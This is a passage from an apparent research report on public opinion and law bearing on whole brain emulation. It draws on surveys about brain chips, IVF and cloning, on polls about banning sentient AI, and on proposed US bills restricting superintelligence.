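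A supporter could reply that nobody consents to being born, and that people may create a child if they expect it to have a good life, so what matters is how well the emulation would live. But an emulation, unlike a child, is built from another person's private memories. Even a happy emulation could wrong the woman it came from if she would have hated the idea.

Developers could also propose waking the emulation and asking it. But they would have to create the mind before getting consent to create it. If it said no, they would have to switch it off, and it might say yes only because it was afraid of that.

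The public seems to treat silence much more like refusal than consent. In an August 2023 experiment, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who had died in a car crash. Her friends were considering a service that would recreate her as a virtual android from her messages, pictures and recordings. When nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, 11% found this acceptable. Acceptance was 58% among participants who were then told she had agreed, and 3% among those told she had objected. When her wishes were unknown but her parents agreed, 27% found it acceptable. Asked to imagine themselves in Catherine's place, 28% would have agreed and 59% were against it.

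The android in the story is a simulation built from data, and people might judge a true emulation differently. They might be more lenient if they thought Catherine would live on, or stricter if they thought the copy could suffer.

The purpose would probably matter too. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, a legal paper on AI imitations of the dead, proposes letting relatives use them for memorials and education by default, while requiring explicit consent for anything else. Its national survey found broad support for those two uses and overwhelming opposition to commercial or political ones, even by relatives. Putting thousands of emulated copies of a dead person to work would be closer to a commercial use than to a memorial.

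Presuming consent to emulation could also cause deaths now by reducing organ donation. If one register covered organs and emulation, some people would leave it to avoid being emulated, and hospitals could not transplant their kidneys either. In the worked example, 100 people moving from "no objection" to "no" would mean 45 fewer donations, while changing the default added eight. Separate registers would reduce the risk, but many people would probably confuse them, as the Australian organ donors did.

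A plan that needs ten carefully chosen volunteers would gain little from an opt-out default, since the people who became donors by saying nothing would not have been screened. Asking people directly is more promising. In an American survey that Sweeney and colleagues cite, the main reason respondents had not taken part in brain donation was that nobody had asked them.

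## Brain implants: treatment, enhancement and pressure to follow

Brain implants are a better guide than cryonics or organ donation to how the public feels about altering a working brain, because the people who receive them are alive. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant whose electrical pulses control their tremors. A newer type, the brain-computer interface, records brain activity and turns it into commands, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to move. No company yet sells an implant that makes healthy people think faster, so polls about that use describe a hypothetical product.

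### Chips for faster thinking

The largest American survey on the subject is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022. In 2021, 10,260 adults answered questions about brain chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Of these adults, 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% weren't sure. While 20% would want a chip themselves, 78% would not. So at least 7% wanted a chip without saying that its widespread use would be good for society.

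Americans were less hostile to uploading in Brewer and Cuddy's 2024 survey, where the average answer was only a little below the midpoint. This may be because Brewer and Cuddy asked about developing the technology, whereas Pew Research Center asked about a society in which many people already used it. Someone can favour research on uploading and still dread working alongside thousands of uploads, so opposition to uploading may grow once people picture the results.

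Most respondents (63%) had a moral objection, saying the chips would be "meddling with nature" and would cross a line. This share was 81% among highly religious people and half among the least religious. Although 62% expected chips to make people more productive at work, only 24% thought they would improve people's decisions. About half expected hackers to access users' information "a lot" of the time, and a similar share expected frequent unwanted changes to the brain.

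In the same survey, 83% wanted chips to meet a higher testing standard than medical devices do now. An emulation programme would struggle to satisfy these people, because its first attempts on human brains would probably fail.

The 37% of respondents who had heard at least a little about the idea were about as likely as respondents overall to call it bad for society (55% against 56%). They were more likely to call it good (19% against 13%).

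In 2016, Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of Americans would not want a brain chip, and UPI (2016) reported that 69% were worried about the idea and 34% enthusiastic (respondents could be both). The share who would refuse later rose to 78%, but it is hard to say whether opinion changed, because the 2016 question described a more attractive chip, one that would give a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information".

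### Differences between countries

YouGov (2024) asked adults in 17 markets whether they would consider having a computer chip implanted in their brain if the technology became commercially available. It ran the poll in February 2024, soon after Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced its first human implant. Overall, 20% said they would consider it, and men were more likely to say so than women (25% versus 15%).

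| Market | Would consider a chip |
|---|---|
| India (urban) | 38% |
| Indonesia (online) | 35% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| United States | 11% |
| Great Britain | 11% |

The gap between India and Britain is probably too large to come from sampling alone, but it may exaggerate the difference between the two populations because the Indian sample covered only city dwellers. The Indonesian sample represented only internet users. Still, nearly all the surveys on uploading come from Britain, Finland and the United States. If attitudes to uploading vary between countries as much as attitudes to chips do, those surveys may underestimate how many people elsewhere would accept it.

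The American figure is lower than the 20% who told Pew Research Center that they would want a chip, even though considering a chip is a weaker commitment than wanting one. Pew named a benefit in its earlier question, while YouGov did not say what the chip would do, so people apparently don't want a chip for its own sake.

There is no known newer poll of comparable size on implants for healthy people. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) describes a survey of 500 American consumers by the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of those surveyed, 39% were interested in wearing sensors for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. Neither result shows how many would agree to surgery.

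### Restoring a function or exceeding it

People accept an implant much more readily as treatment, which restores a lost function, than as enhancement, which takes a healthy person beyond normal. Pew Research Center asked the same Americans about four specific uses:

| Use of the implant | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Letting paralysed people move more | 77% | 8% |
| Treating mental decline in old age | 64% | not given |
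| Turning thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

Turning thoughts into text could be either treatment or enhancement. It would let a paralysed woman write to her family again, but an office worker might use it only to avoid typing. Respondents weren't told who would use it, and their opinions were almost evenly divided.

The best evidence on the distinction between treatment and enhancement comes from an experiment. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, Sattler and Pietralla (2022) randomly assigned 1,089 German adults to read about a brain-computer interface used either for medical purposes or to improve performance at work or in their spare time. The device was either implanted or worn on the head. Respondents rated their willingness to use it from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly).

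Describing the purpose as enhancement rather than treatment lowered willingness by 2.09 points, half the scale. Making the device an implant lowered it by only 0.35 points. If the groups were equal in size, average willingness was about 2.9 for treatment and 0.8 for enhancement. A parallel experiment with 1,090 people on devices that stimulate the brain found nearly the same effects (2.22 points for purpose and 0.28 for invasiveness).

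These effects are far larger than the five percentage points that Immordino and colleagues found for the same distinction. However, the German descriptions also varied how much the respondent needed the device. Respondents asked about treatment had to imagine being ill, in which case the device would help them much more and they would have more reason to accept its risks. The two-point drop therefore reflects this difference in need as well as any objection to exceeding normal human ability.

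Sattler and Pietralla suggest further reasons why people judge enhancement more harshly than treatment, including the fear of more intense social competition. Restoring a paralysed man's use of his hand leaves nobody else worse off, but a chip that makes one job candidate think faster puts the others at a disadvantage. In Pew Research Center's survey, 57% expected chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and only 10% expected them to narrow it.

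But acceptance of medical devices also depends on what they treat. According to *Public perceptions of neurotechnologies used to target mood* (2025), Americans rated devices for movement symptoms as more beneficial and acceptable than devices for mood or memory. Memory and mood are closer to what people think of as themselves, and an emulation would have to reproduce both.

Emulation could count as either treatment or enhancement. Uploading a dying woman so that she can stay with her family resembles treatment, at least to people who think she would survive the process. Running 10,000 copies of her at 100 times human speed is extreme enhancement. Most plans for safety research need fast copies, so a campaign that presented uploading as a cure for death would win approval for something quite different from the planned programme.

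### Patients, waiting lists and operations

Patients say they are very willing to have implants. In *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people with a stroke or spinal cord injury whether they would have brain surgery to regain particular functions. The share who said they were very or moderately likely to have it ranged from 70% for grasping and releasing objects to 98% for bladder and bowel control. More severely disabled people were not significantly more willing, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

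Real uptake would be much lower, as Lin and colleagues expect. They recruited through clinics, support groups and similar channels, which attract people who are pursuing recovery. Among respondents, 77% worried about the risks of the operation and 62% about how well the device would last. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, a study of British adults, also found that most worries were about surgery to implant or remove the device.

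Neuralink offers a partial check on such answers. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink says 10,000 patients have signed up* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company's president said 10,000 people had signed up for the implant, when only 12 had received one. *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, reports that surgeons in London operated on seven trial participants between October and December, though the first of them may already have been among the 12. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants and had received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, a late study meant to provide the evidence for a product's approval, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). People with the progressive nerve disease ALS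 may be eligible, but the implant remains experimental.

The 2025 list therefore had over 300 people for every participant a year later. This gap has a different cause from the similar one between interest and enrolment in cryonics. Cryonics providers accept nearly anyone who pays, so low membership shows that few people go through with it. Neuralink decides how many operations to perform, and in 2025 it considered only people with paralysis. Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 would have agreed to surgery if offered it. Neuralink warns in its *Patient Registry* that joining neither enrols people in a trial nor guarantees them a place, so signing up doesn't commit them to anything.

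Thirty operations show that some people will let a company put an experimental device in their brains when they have a lot to gain. For an emulation project that needs ten volunteers, this evidence is more relevant than a poll of healthy adults. But Lin and colleagues warn that severely disabled patients may be especially susceptible to optimistic accounts of new technology, and may agree to surgery without understanding what it offers. People with terminal illnesses would be similarly vulnerable if a developer told them a scan could save them.

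### A switch, and no surgery

Pew Research Center asked whether two changes would make chips for faster thinking more acceptable. 59% said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, 31% said this would make no difference, and 9% said it would make them less acceptable. 53% said the chips would be more acceptable if no surgery were needed, and 36% said this would make no difference.

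Pew Research Center did not report how many people would want a chip they could turn off. *Fortune* took these results to mean that six in ten Americans would consider one, but that misreads the question, because someone who opposes the implant may find it slightly less objectionable with a switch and still refuse it. The German experiment suggests that removing the surgery, at least, changes attitudes only modestly. Average ratings of an implant and a wearable device differed by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

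The Pew researcher Alec Tyson interpreted the preference for a switch as a wish for control. "If I can control this technology, then I’m more open to it," he said in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022). Vanian points out that today's implants don't turn off like a smartphone and can stay in the brain for years. A surgeon can remove one, but that requires a second operation.

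Destructive scanning lacks both features that made Americans more open to brain chips. It destroys the brain, so a person who regrets it can't go back. An operator could switch the emulation off, but that would not restore the person's previous life. Being unable to reverse the scan matters most for anyone who agrees to one before a natural death.

### Whether reluctant people would follow

A supporter of emulation might reply that initial reluctance hardly matters, because competition will overcome it. On this view, a few workers get chips, do better work and win promotion, and their colleagues then get chips to keep up. Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulations also relies on competition.

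In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 60% of Americans thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, while 38% thought that most would not. But people who feel pressure may not give in to it. Respondents were also predicting other people's feelings, and such predictions can be badly wrong. In 2013, for example, Americans greatly overestimated other people's wish for life extension. Pew reports no question on whether respondents themselves would get a chip if their colleagues had one.

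The nearest evidence on yielding to pressure is Sattler and Pietralla's finding that people under more stress were more willing to use both kinds of device for enhancement. They suggest that people facing demands at work might take more risks than they want to. Their data can't show this, because they measured stress by asking, for example, how often people had felt unable to control important things in their lives. Stressed people may want help with their own problems, whether or not their colleagues have a device.

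They also found that religious people judged enhancement less acceptable but were not significantly less willing to use the devices, which they say could indicate double standards. If so, disapproval would do little to stop people from using them. But both estimates for interfaces were tiny (a drop of 0.02 points in acceptability and 0.01 in willingness for each point of religiosity), and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Across all respondents, acceptability and willingness to use an interface were closely correlated (0.83).

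A simple model shows what a survey would have to measure. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers get a chip at once, matching the share of Americans who wanted one. Another 28 never will, borrowing the share who refused enhancement whatever the benefit in Immordino and colleagues' survey. Each of the other 52 follows once a certain share of the workforce has a chip:

- If these thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, adoption stops at about 42 workers, because 20 + 0.52 × 42 is about 42.
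- If they are spread evenly from 0% to 50%, each group that joins persuades enough others to keep the process going until all 52 have followed, and adoption reaches 72.

With the same number of initial enthusiasts, pressure could lead most workers to get a chip or leave most without one, depending on how readily people follow one another. None of these polls measured that. Laws would also affect the outcome. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring implants, but such a ban would not necessarily stop an employer from promoting workers who chose to have them.

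Competition at work would also affect uploading differently from chips. A reluctant accountant might get a chip to keep her job if it made her more productive. But if her employer could fill every post with copies of a better accountant, uploading would not save her job, and she would have little professional reason to do it. Her family might influence her more. In the American cryonics survey, some respondents said they would be more likely to sign up for cryonics if their loved ones did.

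## IVF and human cloning: opinion before and after a technology works

Supporters of emulation respond to discouraging polls by arguing that people reject strange technologies until they work. Their best example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* makes this argument using IVF and the contraceptive pill, and Commonweal sums up the history of IVF as "It worked. End of story." Human reproductive cloning, which would give a child the same genes as an existing person, is a counterexample, because most Americans still condemn it thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

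### Before the first IVF birth

The usual account is that the public disapproved of IVF until a healthy baby was born. Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's book of the same name, gives figures that seem to support this. In a 1969 poll, more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were "against God's will". In 1978, after the first IVF birth, 60% thought IVF should be available to anyone who wanted it.

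The two figures can't show whether opinion changed, because the first covers three practices and the second covers only one. The 60% also matches a Gallup result from August 1978, but Gallup asked about helping a husband and wife, not about anyone who wanted a child. Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about IVF both before and after the birth.

Most people probably had no opinion on IVF before the first IVF birth. The sociologist Bernard Barber told a US government panel that the early debate had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites. His statement appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which also reprints two polls from 1978. Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, had published no article on human IVF in the eight years before the birth.

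Many of the people who did follow the research opposed it. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that early embryos might deserve protection because they are alive and develop continuously into later stages of human life. The theologian Paul Ramsey worried that the child could not consent. His own argument set aside the question of discarded embryos, but he observed that anyone who thinks an individual human life begins before birth must consider IVF immoral, because doctors have to be willing to discard embryos that don't meet their standards. According to Chertman in *The Pursuit of Parenthood*, the Nobel laureate James Watson was also a critic. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* describes an earlier researcher, Petrucci, who abandoned his work on embryos after the Vatican condemned it. *Robert Edwards*, an article on the scientist who developed IVF with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, describes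 the reactions of British bodies, including the Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association, as "almost visceral".

### August 1978

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Ten days later Gallup began asking Americans about the procedure. By then, 93% had heard or read about her.

Interviewers explained how doctors had fertilised the egg and implanted the embryo. They said some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because "it would allow a husband and wife to have a child" who could not otherwise have one. They then asked, "Which point of view comes closer to your own?" They also asked whether people, if they were married, wanted a child and couldn't have one, "would or would not be willing to undergo this procedure".

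In the same week, the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 American women. Its questions separated several kinds of acceptance:

| Question | Who answered | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should married couples who can't otherwise have children be able to use IVF? | Women (Harris) | 85% | not given |
| Do you favour the operation? | All adults (Gallup) | 60% | 27% |
| Do you approve of the procedure? | Women (Harris) | 52% | 24% |
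| Would you undergo it if you couldn't have a child? | All adults (Gallup) | 53% | 36% |
| Would you consider it if you couldn't have a baby? | Women (Harris) | 48% | 44% |

Far more women would have let couples use IVF than approved of it, but most wanted limits on its use. Only 24% wanted it available immediately, while 63% would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects. Three-quarters would have allowed it only after every other method had failed, and 22% would have let infertile single women use it.

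Catholics favoured the operation by 56% to 32%, despite the Church's opposition. People who had been to church in the past week favoured it by 51% to 35%, but split evenly, 44% to 44%, on whether they would have it themselves.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that experience won the public over. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people who expect the public to get used to cloning are rewriting history, because the public's first reaction to IVF was approval. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* notes that hostile coverage in 1978 did not reflect majority opinion. Reason's other example, the pill, has a similar weakness, because the professor it quotes was surprised to find that most of his students, including the regular churchgoers, already favoured dispensing it.

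The birth itself may still have persuaded people within days. If so, much depended on the health of one baby. Doctors gave her more than 60 tests in her first days, according to *A Baby Named Louise*, and the newspaper group that bought her parents' story would pay in full only if she had no serious disability. Brown later wrote that critics could have blocked further IVF if anything had been wrong with her. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* points out that the British press also chose to focus on the couple's happiness rather than on the technique and its possible uses.

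### IVF becomes ordinary

*The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) put the number of IVF babies at more than a million after 25 years. Scientific American's *Special delivery* (2008) put it at over 3.5 million by 2008. Both figures are loose minimums, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. Pew Research Center's *A third of U.S. adults say they have used fertility treatments* reports that, around the fortieth anniversary of the first IVF birth, 33% of American adults had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had. Fertility treatment includes more than IVF, so fewer than a third would have known an IVF patient.

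Opinion of IVF improved as its use grew. The clearest trend comes from Australia, where *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from an already high 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of US adults called IVF morally acceptable in May 2024 and 10% called it morally wrong. Gallup had not used that wording before, so the result is only roughly comparable with the 60% recorded in 1978. *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US* (Schaeffer, 2024) reports that 70% called access to IVF a good thing and 22% were unsure.

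Kass's objection has persisted while worries about safety have faded. In the 2024 Gallup survey, 43% thought it wrong to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF and 49% thought it acceptable. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of Americans favoured making their destruction illegal. The birth of healthy children showed that IVF was safe enough to use, but did not settle what doctors owed to the embryos they didn't use. Similarly, a successful emulation would show that the method worked, but not whether its operators may delete the spare copies.

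### Cloning since Dolly

Dolly, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. In Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), a poll of 1,031 Americans, 13% approved of cloning to let parents have a twin of their child later, while 33% approved of cloning to give infertile couples more embryos and a better chance of conceiving.

Gallup has asked about cloning almost every year since 2001. Interviewers read out a list of issues and ask whether each is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal. The figures below come from Gallup's *Cloning*:

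| Year | Cloning humans: acceptable | Cloning humans: wrong | Cloning animals: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 88% | 31% |
| 2005 | 9% | 87% | 35% |
| 2010 | 9% | 88% | 31% |
| 2015 | 15% | 81% | 34% |
| 2018 | 16% | 81% | 40% |
| 2021 | 13% | 86% | 36% |
| 2023 | 12% | 84% | 34% |
| 2025 | 8% | 87% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 86% | 27% |

Acceptance of human cloning more than doubled between 2001 and 2018, but nearly all of that gain has since disappeared. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* notes that extramarital affairs and human cloning have typically been the least accepted of the behaviors surveyed, and Republicans, Democrats and independents all rate cloning low.

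In January 2003, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning intended to produce a human birth should be illegal. Hardly anyone wants to ban cryonics, by contrast. Legislators also moved quickly against cloning. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, whereas Parliament had taken more than a decade after Louise Brown's birth to approve a legal framework for IVF. In 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The US Congress never passed a general ban, though several states did.

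As of 2026, nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby, so polls can't show how people would react to one. By August 1978, in contrast, Americans had seen photographs of a child conceived by IVF. Opinion on cloning might change if a healthy cloned toddler appeared on television.

Animal cloning offers a partial check, because it works, and it is still unpopular after thirty years. In 2026 only 27% of Americans called it morally acceptable, the lowest figure in the series. Acceptance of several unrelated practices, including birth control, fell in the same survey, so the latest drop may have little to do with cloning. But even at its peak in 2018, acceptance of animal cloning was only 40%. People evidently do not always come to accept a technology once it works, at least when it does little for them personally.

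### Where emulation fits

IVF and cloning differ in at least four ways that could explain why the public accepted one and not the other.

IVF produced a child whom anyone could see was healthy, while neither human cloning nor emulation has so far produced a person. A successful emulation would help public acceptance, but less than a healthy baby did for IVF, because a computer voice claiming to be someone's late husband would sound much like a chatbot trained on his letters. People would have to trust experts to tell them which it was. Emulation's early failures might also be harder to overlook, because a damaged emulation might be able to say that it was suffering. IVF researchers lost about 200 transferred embryos before their first success, but even Kass was unsure in 1971 what moral status an embryo had.

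IVF also met a desire that many people already had. In the Harris survey, 28% of women had tried for a year to get pregnant without success or heard from a doctor that they would have trouble having a baby. Very few people have wanted a genetic copy of themselves. Emulation resembles IVF in this respect if developers offer it to dying people who want to stay with their families, which was the most popular hope in the Nottingham survey. Offering it as a way to run thousands of fast researchers would make it resemble cloning instead, because hardly anyone personally wants that.

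There was only one IVF child when 60% of Americans came out in favour of IVF, so knowing people who had used it can't explain the first wave of support, though it may well explain some of the later growth. If a plan had ten volunteers and each knew 500 people, at most 5,000 people would know one of them. Emulations could talk to millions of strangers, but those who already distrust them may not be reassured. The small plans therefore resemble cloning more than IVF, because only mass uploading could let many people personally know someone who had uploaded.

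The last difference is that cloning copies one person's genes, while IVF combines two people's, as ordinary conception does. Emulation would go further and copy memories and character as well. In the 1998 poll, approval was 20 points higher when cloning helped infertile couples than when it gave parents a later twin, which suggests that copying isn't the whole objection. Ten thousand copies of a living scientist's colleague would be much closer to what people seem to dislike about clones than a single emulation of someone who has died, which would have no living original.

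Two cases can suggest causes but not establish them. IVF and human cloning differ in all four respects, so their histories can't show which one matters, or whether the cause is something else, such as a feeling that a child should have two genetic parents. Supporters also tend to choose examples that ended in acceptance. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that repelled people when they were new, including those that never caught on, and count how many later won approval.

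The Helsinki group's story is the nearest thing to a test for emulation. In the story the upload works, yet readers were still close to neutral on average. Reading about a fictional success is a much weaker test than seeing a real one, but the result suggests that doubt about whether uploading works is not the only thing limiting approval.

Even if success would persuade people, someone has to fund the work first. IVF did not need majority public support to reach its first birth. Edwards had money from the Ford Foundation until its scientific advisers decided that other research was more promising, and he and Steptoe could then continue with a laboratory and a modest number of patients. A programme that needs $120 billion for microscopes would have to win over taxpayers before it had results to show them. In August 1978, after newspapers had reported the birth of a healthy baby, Gallup's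 analysts concluded that most Americans would approve of federal funding for IVF research, although none of the questions they published was about funding. Harris did ask about it, and women opposed federal funding by 50% to 42%.

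## Laws and bans: whether the public would permit emulation

An emulation programme that had volunteers and funding could still be illegal. Legislators outlawed human cloning before anyone had done it, and recent American AI bills are worded broadly enough to cover emulations, whether or not their sponsors intended this.

### Support for banning sentient AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey provides the fullest data on American attitudes to digital minds. The Sentience Institute, which researches the moral standing of animals and digital minds, has run it since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports one nationally representative survey from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. Sentient AI here means AI that can have good and bad experiences. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% a ban on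 sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

The 69% figure is probably a little high. It comes from a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the survey in more detail, and its percentages for such questions exclude people who had no opinion. If a tenth of respondents had none, 69% would be about 62% of everyone. The surrounding questions may also have raised support. The supplement focused on risk and safety, whereas the main 2023 survey focused on how people should treat AI and found only 61.5% support for the ban. The two surveys used separate samples, so the eight-point gap isn't a precise measure of the effect of framing, but it is too large to attribute to sampling error.

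*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute surveyed Americans again in 2024 and 2025, but it gives no new figures on bans. The published results therefore come from a time when far fewer people had worked with capable AI, and support for a ban could have risen or fallen considerably since then.

### Whether an emulated person counts as sentient AI

The AIMS questionnaire's definition of "robots/AIs" included "virtual copies of human brains", so anyone who supported a ban on sentience in robots and AIs was literally supporting a ban on sentient copies of brains. Most respondents probably pictured a robot or a chatbot. A large majority liked the general idea of a ban, but their answers don't show that they had considered emulation and rejected it.

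The survey also measured how much moral concern people felt for different kinds of AI, and they felt the most for exact digital copies of human brains. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between emulated people and other AI, and it suggests that the public sees a difference.

But people can care about a being and still want to stop others from making it. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. Since 61.5% of the main 2023 sample also wanted to ban it, at least roughly a third must have held both views. These views are consistent, just as someone can want to outlaw the breeding of flat-faced dogs and still treat those dogs kindly. Sympathy for emulated people could therefore lead to calls for a ban as easily as calls for rights.

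Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) defend a position of this kind in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*. They recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI until its risks are better understood, because it might suffer on an enormous scale. They think the worst outcome is a society that has conscious AI and wrongly believes it feels nothing. People would be less likely to make that mistake about an emulation than about most AI, since an emulation would remember having a body and could describe what it felt. The recommendation still seems to apply to emulations, because the authors accept that a mind might run on something other than living tissue. They also reject the argument that conscious AI would be safer because it could understand human values, which closely resembles the argument for developing emulation first.

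Most supporters of a ban seem to have a different motive. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about AI tended to be less concerned about its treatment, and that people who saw AI as a threat were less likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AI. Evidence that emulations can suffer would do little to win over this group, though evidence that emulations are safe might do more.

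Being closer to human doesn't seem to protect a technology from public opposition either. AIMS respondents also showed strong support for a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and Pauketat and colleagues report general opposition to mind uploading. But Brewer and Cuddy asked about uploading without first asking about extinction and threats from AI, and found opinion only slightly below neutral.

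### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill still shows how legislators might define the AI they want to restrict.

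*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. News coverage described a ban on AI that exceeds human ability. A faithful emulation of a capable adult would match human performance from its first day, even if it ran at ordinary speed and was never copied.

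The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of them, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several others. An emulated safety researcher would have trouble with most of them:

| What the bill would ban | How an emulated researcher compares |
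|---|---|
| Matching or exceeding human performance across many tasks | She matches it if the emulation works |
| Being easy to modify so as to reach that level | Her operators can add speed or copies |
| Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | This is close to the purpose of the plan |
| Capacity to deceive humans | Nearly any adult can do this |
| Capacity to modify its own functions | She changes her own connections whenever she learns |
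| Capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | It depends on her training |

The emulation's best legal argument would be that she is not an "artificial intelligence system". The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose definition other American laws have borrowed, describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". If a court applied that definition, she could reply that her objectives were her own and that her intelligence was copied from nature. The prosecutor would point out that she runs on a machine and that her employer sets her tasks. The outcome is uncertain enough that most laboratory directors would not risk twenty years in prison on it.

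The prohibition would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Donors and anyone who kept a saved copy could therefore be at risk. Sanders and Casar would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. If the ban covered emulations, officials would be supervising the deletion of something many people regarded as a person.

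None of this shows that the sponsors want to forbid emulation. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Reason argues that the bill's wording is broad enough to outlaw AI already in use, in which case emulations would be only one of many things banned. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill might allow emulated researchers who only checked other systems for safety, but not any who designed a successor.

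### Bills that count computation, or fear self-awareness

Other bills would affect emulation in different ways. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines an advanced AI system by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. Nobody trains an emulation in the usual sense, so it might escape. But it learns as it runs, and a regulator could call that training. Suppose that an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second at human speed:

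10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years

At 100 times human speed, it would reach the threshold in under 12 days.

A limit on hardware could restrict emulation without lawmakers having to decide what an emulation is. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. An emulation programme would then have to compete for existing computers. The draft also quotes an open letter's concern about "nonhuman minds". A supporter of emulation could reply that an emulated person has a human mind, but 10,000 copies of that person would raise much the same fear of being outnumbered.

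*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Brad Sherman's office, describes a bill aimed at the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. Sherman wants research on how to stop AI from becoming self-aware and ambitious. Emulation would produce such a creature, and its supporters present this as an advantage because the objectives would be a human's.

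### Cryonics under funeral law

Restrictions on cryonics show that a practice can be illegal even where hardly anyone campaigns against it. British Columbia's Cremation, Interment and Funeral Services Act forbids selling or offering to sell arrangements to preserve human remains, by cryonics or other means, in the expectation of resuscitating them. The Act does not make it an offence to be preserved. Chemical fixation for later emulation might fall outside it, since scanning destroys the remains instead of resuscitating them, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

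France is stricter. Its law provides for burial or cremation. In January 2006 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against a son who wanted to keep his father's body in a freezer, holding that public order and public health justified the restriction. French law does let people leave their bodies to medical teaching and research, so a laboratory might be allowed to scan a donated brain even though the donor's family could not legally store it for revival.

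American cryonics providers rely on a similar distinction. They generally receive bodies as anatomical gifts, under laws that allow people to donate their remains to research. A project that scanned brains after death could probably rely on the same laws, at least until someone tried to run an emulation from the scans.

### Scanning a living person

Destructive scanning of a living volunteer would be homicide almost everywhere. Most American states follow the Uniform Determination of Death Act or something close to it, under which a person is dead when all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Slicing the brain meets that test, even if a running emulation claims to be the volunteer.

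The volunteer's consent would not help the technicians, because consent is no defence to murder. In England, they would also fail if they argued that they never intended to kill her because they expected her to wake up in the computer. An intention to cause grievous bodily harm is enough for murder, and anyone who slices her brain intends that.

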